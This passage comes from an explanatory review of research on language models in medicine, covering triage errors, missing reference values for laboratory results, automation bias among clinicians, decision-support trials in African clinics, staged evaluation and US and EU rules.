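Here, requiring the model to answer with a letter was associated with fewer missed emergencies, the reverse of the first experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore narrowed their claim to the one in the paper's current title, that format matters as well as ability. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on small models with downloadable weights, also found effects in both directions. When the cases were in a patient's words, requiring a letter lowered one model's accuracy by 17 points and raised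 a larger model's by 10.

Much of the 50% may come from the scoring. The scale has no letter for "today", and every free-text answer that counted as too low received the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate the effect of the scoring from a change in the advice itself, because each format produced a new answer.

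The reply doesn't show that the models are reliable, either. All six often underestimated the urgency of the asthma case without clinical data, whatever the format. The physician who checked the answers doubted that this patient needed an emergency department, so the disagreement is partly about what care the patient needed. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Its recorded error rate on the four emergency cases without added remarks or obstacles was one in four.

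Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the January 2026 product sometimes recommended waiting when three physicians had agreed on emergency care. In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the same cases can produce an error rate of 17% or 50% depending on the format. Both groups accept that tidy written cases differ from real messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their response to reviewers that real users would give poorer information and so would probably get no better advice, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues counter that real users can answer questions. A test with several rounds of conversation would help settle this disagreement.

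More recent figures still show a problem, though a smaller one. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. On 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

### What these studies miss about reference values

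Neither Bean's trial nor the ChatGPT Health study by Ramaswamy and colleagues removed reference values from a prompt. Bean's scenarios centred on symptoms that people could describe without specialised terms. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave results with their reference ranges in half of the cases and withheld the results in the other half. The difference between the halves therefore combines the effects of the results, the ranges, the vital signs and the examination.

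A patient who types only "my TSH is 5.2" falls between these conditions. The studies can't show how often a chatbot would misread that number or how much the missing reference interval would contribute to those errors. They do show that people omit important facts when they choose what to type, and that a model can misjudge urgency even when it has the interval.

A paired test of the same cases with and without reference ranges is still missing. It would take little work because both research groups have released their cases, and someone could delete only the ranges from the 30 cases with clinical data. Borderline cases would be the most useful, such as a mildly underactive thyroid, a slightly low platelet count and mildly raised liver enzymes.

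The free-text answers in the reply also suggest another way to handle missing measurements. In 34 of the 48 answers on the four emergency cases, the advice depended on information the model did not have. A typical answer was to go to the emergency department if glucose is above 250. The patient then compares their own measurement with the model's limit. This works only if the limit is right and the patient owns a meter, so developers should take such limits from a checked table.

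### When the chatbot sounds the alarm

Chatbots also overestimate the severity of patients' laboratory results. Meyer and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, in which ChatGPT did so in 31% of cases. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* (Niu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same study and gives a range of 22% to 33% for ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat, compared with 1% for physicians answering online.

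Meyer and colleagues attribute the false alarms to inconsistent reference intervals, and patients in the study often left the interval out. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare these questions with versions that included the interval. Missing intervals also can't be the whole explanation if the physicians answered the same incomplete questions, because they avoided nearly all of these false alarms. They may have remembered better intervals or been less inclined to treat a small deviation as a disease.

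Niu and colleagues' summary is confusing about overall quality because they write that the chatbots outperformed the physicians, but also that the physicians ranked first in 60% of cases. The overestimation figures are easier to interpret, though they describe models from 2024.

HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that Marvin Kopka's team tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real cases and found that the advice tended to be too cautious across many versions. Such advice can lead to unnecessary appointments, repeat tests and worry, but people don't always follow it. In Bean's trial, participants with a chatbot did not rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did.

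### The case for letting patients ask

A fair assessment has to compare the chatbot with what the patient would otherwise do. Many would search the web, as 46% of patients did to understand their test results in a study cited by Niu and colleagues. Others would ask strangers online. An earlier study by the group whose question lists are described below found GPT-4's answers to laboratory questions more accurate, helpful and safe than those from Yahoo! Answers users.

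Explanations may also encourage patients to act on their results. In another study that Niu and colleagues cite, 71% of patients who received an automatic explanation with their results followed up, compared with 49% of those who received only the results. The explanations may not have come from a chatbot, so this supports explaining results in general. In a Colorado study of radiology reports, patients said in 108 of 118 responses that a ChatGPT summary had clarified the original. A few patients were more confused afterwards, and some summaries gave findings too much or too little weight.

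Patients also benefit from getting an answer quickly. Miller had one while she was still waiting for her doctor, and she felt less anxious and better prepared. If a chatbot refused to answer whenever the reference interval was missing, patients would lose some of that benefit. But a wrong answer can be just as calming as a right one, and her case can't show how often that happens.

The evidence is therefore stronger for using chatbots to understand a report than for using them to decide what to do. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post for US family doctors, makes a similar distinction, listing translating jargon, summarising results and preparing questions for a visit among the low-stakes uses where chatbots can help.

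### Turning results into questions for the doctor

In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these uses. They gave language models the laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines of nine real patients, all aged 69 or over, and asked for questions each patient could bring to an appointment. Three family physicians rated the questions over three rounds, and the researchers revised the prompt after each round. The models produced 486 questions in total.

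In the final round, the physicians tended to rate questions from a small version of Llama 3.2 higher than GPT-4o's on relevance to the patient's health and on their own willingness to answer them. The small model can run on a clinic's own computer, which matters for privacy. But its questions varied more than GPT-4o's in how well they suited a primary care visit.

The researchers then showed 30 of GPT-4o's questions to 134 adults. On a five-point scale, 25 questions averaged at least 3.5 for understandability and 19 for usefulness. The adults judged questions for hypothetical patients, and nobody took a list to a real appointment, so the study doesn't show whether the lists improve care. He and colleagues still want a clinician to review the questions before patients see them.

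A question list needs fewer reference values than a diagnosis because the doctor makes the comparison, but it doesn't avoid the problem completely. He et al. used fixed ranges to find patients with abnormal results, including 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL for creatinine in men and 0.5 to 1.1 in women. By these ranges, a creatinine of 1.2 is normal for a man and high for a woman. If the model doesn't know the patient's sex, the question "Why is my creatinine high?" may be based on a false premise. "Is 1.2 normal for me, and has it changed since my last test?" works for either patient.

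## Use by clinicians

A clinician can catch an error that a patient would miss, by examining the patient, looking up a reference limit or ordering another test. Hospitals often rely on this review as their main safeguard. But researchers don't seem to have published a trial in which they gave clinicians a wrong reference interval and counted how many noticed. The closest evidence comes from trials of AI-written reports and decision support, and from experiments in which researchers gave doctors other kinds of wrong advice.

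### A randomized trial of nerve test reports

Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, tested INSPIRE at a hospital in Haifa, Israel. The system drafts reports on nerve conduction studies and electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles. The researchers assessed 363 patients in early 2025, enrolled 200 adults, and randomly assigned 100 to a report by a physician alone and 100 to a report that INSPIRE drafted and a physician revised. Three physicians, who averaged nearly 17 years' experience in these tests, switched groups each day.

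INSPIRE consists of several copies of a GPT-4o-class model, each with its own task, which exchange messages until they agree on a draft. They receive the patient's details, medical history and test results, and can search a textbook. Their reference values come from AANEM's guidelines, so the system does not have to recall them.

Three other specialists scored each report from 0 to 1 without knowing its group. The findings and the diagnosis each counted for half the score. Calling a normal test abnormal, or the reverse, brought the heaviest penalty.

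| | INSPIRE's draft | Draft revised by a physician | Physician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | The same 100 | Another 100 |
| Findings | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall score | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Words | 205 | 93 | 77 |
| Recommendations per report | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The assisted physicians did no better than the unassisted ones (p = 0.32). Gorenshtein and colleagues consider their sample too small to detect a difference. However, if the reports count as independent, the spread of the scores implies a margin of error of only about ±0.03, so a large benefit on this scale is unlikely. Physicians working alone already scored 0.94, which left little room for improvement.

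In the assisted group, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.94 after a physician edited the draft, so these specialists corrected most of its faults. They could see the measurements and had long experience interpreting them. A family doctor who receives the same draft might not do as well.

On its own, INSPIRE recognised 70 of 75 abnormal tests and 23 of 25 normal ones. Most of the seven errors involved borderline results. The trial can't show whether AANEM's limits suit patients in Haifa, because the reviewers used the same limits to decide which tests were normal. The reviewers made one exception, for weak responses from a sensory nerve in the leg in people over 70. The article does not report whether INSPIRE had the same exception, or how it chose the limits for a patient's age and sex.

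The three physicians gave INSPIRE 4.0 out of 5 for improving their reports and 3.7 for trust, but only 2.0 for efficiency and 1.7 for reducing their workload. They blamed an awkward interface that was separate from their reporting software. Gorenshtein and colleagues still think the tool could save time on simple cases. The workload rating is evidence against this, and the trial did not include reporting time as an outcome.

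### A predicted value is not a limit

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The forced vital capacity (FVC) is the total amount, and FEV1 is the amount in the first second. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests obstruction, as in asthma. A low FVC with a normal ratio suggests restriction, meaning the lungs cannot fill fully.

Spirometry reports usually print a predicted value beside each measurement. This is the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height, so many healthy people fall below it. To classify a result, the reader also needs the lower limit of normal, usually the 5th percentile. Suppose the predicted ratio is 0.80 and the patient's is 0.70. If healthy ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lower limit is

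0.80 − 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.72,

and the patient has obstruction. With a standard deviation of 0.07, the limit is 0.68 and the ratio is normal. A tool that knows only the predicted value cannot distinguish between these cases.

In *Accuracy and reproducibility of a large language model in assessing spirometry*, Al-Otaibi, Alahmadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.5 the reports of 150 tests from two hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, along with chapters from a standard manual. They told the model to extract the measured and predicted values and to define obstruction as a ratio below the lower limit of normal. The article does not list the lower limits among the extracted values or state whether the reports included them. If the reports did not, the model lacked the number it needed to apply the definition.

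| Clinicians' reading | Tests | ChatGPT agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72 | 52 (72%) |
| Restriction | 32 | 23 (72%) |
| Obstruction | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Test too poor to interpret | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Mixed or nonspecific | 3 | 0 |

The 27% figure may understate how often the model detected obstruction. The published predictive values imply that ChatGPT classified 18 tests as "mixed", a category that requires both a low ratio and a low FVC, while the clinicians put only one test there. Some of the 19 cases counted as missed may be among those 18. In those cases, the model would have detected the obstruction but assessed the FVC differently from the clinicians.

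Missing limits are only one possible cause of the errors. The model also had to judge the shape of the curves, and the clinicians may have known more about the patients. The model's answers also varied between runs, with any two of the three runs agreeing on 61% to 79% of tests. Giving the model the same tests with and without the lower limits in the prompt would show how much the limits matter. Ordinary software can calculate the limits from reference equations, but it has to use the right set, since the two hospitals used different ones.

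### One normal range for every patient

*MotionDecipher* (Ma, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on how people walk. Cameras and force plates record the angles and forces at each joint through a full stride. Code compares every point with a normal range, selects the important features and finds a similar example written by an expert. Kimi-K2, a language model from China, then writes the description.

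The normal range comes from 46 controls and is the same for every patient, regardless of age or weight. It is narrow because its limits are one standard deviation either side of the mean. If values are normally distributed, about 32% of healthy people fall outside the range at any given point in the stride, compared with 5% for a reference interval. A clinician who reads "increased" in such a report could easily think the finding is rarer than it is.

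Ma and colleagues tested MotionDecipher on 120 patients by comparing its reports with those of the gait laboratory's experts. On a score for linking each movement to the right body part and phase of the stride, it reached 0.91, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 3 and 0.63 for GPT-5. Its score fell to 0.68 when the researchers removed the code that turns the signals into features, including the comparison with the normal range. This drop supports leaving comparisons to code, although the removed code also did other jobs.

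The system scored about equally well across age groups, but that doesn't prove one reference range suits all ages. The experts probably compared patients with the same controls, in which case any mismatch between patients and controls would affect their reports too. Ma and colleagues describe the controls as "typically developing", a term that normally refers to children, but 12 of the 120 patients were 60 or older.

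MotionDecipher cut analysis and drafting from 4–6 hours to about two minutes per patient. Experts found missing statements or imprecise wording in 4 of 60 descriptions. No clinicians used the reports to treat patients, so it isn't known how much of the saved time would go into checking them.

### Decision support in working clinics

Trials in ordinary practice are rare. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies that found only 19 prospective randomized trials using real-world data.

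*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial described here, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, a private company. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The software read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its suggestions.

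The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the assisted patients and 9% of the others.

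Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of clinicians without it. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

Better notes do not guarantee better care. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits to Penda clinics. Physicians who reviewed records from the study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded visits from the same study, the reductions were 19% and 22%. But the later trial found no clear difference in treatment failure.

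*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter check in two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site saw the same patients as the health workers and assessed the care plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. According to Raman and colleagues' summary, the health workers liked the assisted notes and reconsidered which tests to order, but became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

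None of these studies isolated the effect of reference values. A trial that did would face a general difficulty described in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). The outcomes that matter most, such as death, have many causes besides the tool, while outcomes that are easy to attribute to the tool may matter less. For a tool that interprets measurements, a reasonable compromise is to count wrong classifications that changed a treatment or referral.

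### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Language models can give clinicians results based on a wrong reference value. In Nairobi, Kenya, an earlier version of the Penda tool flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although healthy people's blood carries slightly less oxygen at the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The model had no local guidelines in its prompt and relied on what it had learned in training.

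Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report this case in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 consultations from 2024. Physicians judged the tool's advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 67 of those (58%). Helpful advice reduced a risk in only about 22% of the cases where it could have. The review found no patients who had come to harm.

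The way the reviewers counted may explain part of the gap between 58% and 22%, which seems to suggest that clinicians prefer bad advice. In most of the 37 cases with major concerns, the model had failed to object to something wrong in the clinician's own notes. A clinician who kept the original plan in such a case would count as following harmful advice, which raises the 58% figure. Ignoring a helpful warning would count as rejecting good advice, which lowers the 22% figure.

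In the later trial, clinicians also often under-used the alerts. Of 1,000 red alerts, reviewers judged 918 safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 195 in full and 573 in part.

Experiments with planted errors give clearer evidence of over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors got significantly lower diagnostic scores than those given advice without them, so the training evidently did not protect them fully.

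Experience does not fully protect clinicians from wrong AI suggestions either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop may be different with a real product.

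Doctors don't always follow the software closely. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before specialist visits. The researchers could not distinguish notes physicians wrote with its help from notes written without it. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but they may also have ignored it.

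### A citation can make matters worse

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the obvious remedy, which is to show the source of each reference value. In that study, 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but using the model also led to false reliance.

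| | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

A citation made the physicians more likely to accept the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not account for the whole effect. But the pattern is plausible, because people take a reference as evidence even when they don't read it.

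If a tool applies the wrong limit to 20 of 1,000 patients, clinicians would accept fewer than two of these errors if they rejected wrong advice 92% of the time, but 13 if they rejected it 35% of the time. The true number could be higher, because these percentages cover only physicians who already had the right answer. Many clinicians do not know the limit for a three-year-old or a pregnant woman from memory, so they have nothing to compare the tool's limit with.

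Explanations are not a reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two experiments. In one, visual explanations failed to remove the effect of biased advice. In the other, written explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

The display should therefore help the clinician spot a mismatch in a few seconds. The example below uses the earlier reading of 48 metres per second from Lubumbashi and assumes the patient is a 55-year-old man.

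| What to display | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Result and limit, in the same unit | 48 m/s, lower limit 50 m/s | Wrong unit or implausible limit |
| Source and version | Device maker's European limits, with their date | Outdated or borrowed table |
| Population | European standards, no Congolese values available | Limit from the wrong group |
| Patient details used | Man, 55, limb temperature | Wrong age or sex, or a cold limb |
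| Effect of another published limit | Normal by the US limit for men of his age (47 m/s) | False certainty about a borderline result |

The last row is probably the most useful, because it gives a clinician who doesn't know the limit a reason to question it. The row should appear only when another suitable limit would change the classification. If every result carried a warning, staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

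### Steps to release

Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating medical models in stages, testing a benchmark's assumptions before relying on its score. A clinic evaluating a tool that interprets measurements can start with the paired test on past cases and then go through three more stages.

In the next stage, a silent run, the software interprets current patients' results, but nobody treating them sees its output. A reviewer checks whether it chose the right limit for each patient and whether it withheld a classification when the table had no suitable row. Unlike many test cases, real records have missing ages, unusual units and results from outside laboratories.

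Before using the tool with patients, the clinic should also test its staff by giving them past cases in which the tool displays a deliberately wrong limit and counting how many of these errors they catch. This would provide the evidence that published trials lack, at no risk to patients. If staff catch 54 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 80% and 95%. That range should be somewhat wider if a few people did most of the readings.

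In the supervised pilot, clinicians use the tool for real patients and a senior colleague reviews the cases. Each clinician should record a reading before seeing the tool's. The clinic can then measure over-reliance by counting how often clinicians changed a right reading to a wrong one after seeing the tool's, though recording first may not prevent this. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

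The clinic should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, because a result that falls just short is tempting to excuse afterwards. The marks below are examples, and a clinic should set stricter ones where an error could do more harm.

| Stage | Example of a pass mark | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run, 300 patients | No wrong limits, which puts the error rate below about 1% | Correct the table or the code and run it on new patients |
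| Staff test, 60 planted errors | Staff catch at least 54 | Change the display and repeat with new cases |
| Supervised pilot, 200 patients | No urgent result called normal, and no more right readings changed to wrong than the reverse | Stop the pilot and review every case |

One named person, such as a senior laboratory scientist or physician, should be responsible for the reference table, with a deputy for absences. This person approves each new row, records its source, and can switch off a test's interpretation without waiting for a committee. If the laboratory as a whole is responsible, an outdated limit can stay in place because everyone assumes someone else has checked it.

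### Monitoring and retesting

The clinic should keep its test cases and rerun them after every change to the tool or its data.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | The model ignores the supplied limit or words the result differently | The full paired test, including the altered-interval prompt |
| New assay or instrument | Old limits no longer fit the results | Every case that uses that measurement, against the new limits |
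| New row or limit in the table | Wrong unit, patient group or date | Cases just above and below the limit, and neighbouring groups |

Contracts should require the supplier to announce model updates in advance, since a hosted model can change without any action by the clinic. Settings can also change by accident. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error that staff had to find and correct briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the AI tool.

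Clinicians need a quick way to replace a limit they consider wrong. For each override, the software should log the result, the limit it displayed, the table version, the clinician's replacement and the reason. The table's owner can then look for patterns. If staff override the haemoglobin limit for 8 of 10 pregnant patients but only 1 of 100 others, the row for pregnancy is probably wrong or missing.

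A low override rate is harder to interpret because it may mean either that the limits are right or that nobody checks them. A monthly review of 30 randomly chosen cases without an override would help show which is true. When the owner finds a wrong limit, the clinic can also use the logged table version to identify earlier patients whose results may have been misclassified.

### What the rules require

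No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires a language model to display the reference value behind each answer. The clearest requirements apply to laboratory tests.

| Rule or guideline | What it covers | Does it require the reference values? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and FDA guidance on decision support | Software that advises clinicians | Not by name, but clinicians must be able to review the basis of the advice |
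| FDA labelling rule for laboratory tests, 21 CFR 809.10 | Test kits and similar products | Yes, with the population and how the maker established the range |
| EU Regulation 2017/746 | Laboratory tests, including some software | Yes, in the instructions, where relevant |
| EU Regulation 2017/745 | Other medical devices, including diagnostic software | Not by name |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, including many medical devices | Not by name |
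| TRIPOD-LLM and CHART | Published studies | Not by name |

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, signals from a laboratory test instrument, or patterns from a device that records signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline. It must support a health professional's decision. And the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

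A tool that does not show its threshold would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because a clinician cannot review a comparison without seeing both numbers. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the software's logic and data in plain language and pointing out missing or unexpected inputs. The exemption does not cover tools for patients. MotionDecipher reads continuous signals, so it would probably fail the first condition and count as a device.

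The US labelling rule for laboratory tests comes closest to the display recommended above. Manufacturers must state the expected values, how they established the range and which population it describes. Separate federal rules require laboratories to make their reference intervals available to whoever ordered the test. But these requirements apply only to manufacturers and laboratories.

European law treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. Under Regulation 2017/745, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. If the software mainly interprets laboratory results, Regulation 2017/746 may apply instead. That regulation requires the instructions for use to give reference intervals in normal and affected populations where relevant. A developer could comply by printing the intervals in a manual,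 so the rule does not guarantee that a clinician will see the interval beside the result.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Developers must give users the information they need to interpret the output, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it. For medical devices, these duties were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028, so developers should check the date now in force.

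TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, both published in 2025, are reporting checklists for researchers and set no requirements for products. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both include items on the model and the prompts. A complete prompt would show any reference values the researchers supplied, but neither checklist has an item on whether they supplied any or which population the values describe. Journals could easily add one. A hospital that wants the screen to show the reference value, its source and its population should write this into the purchase contract.
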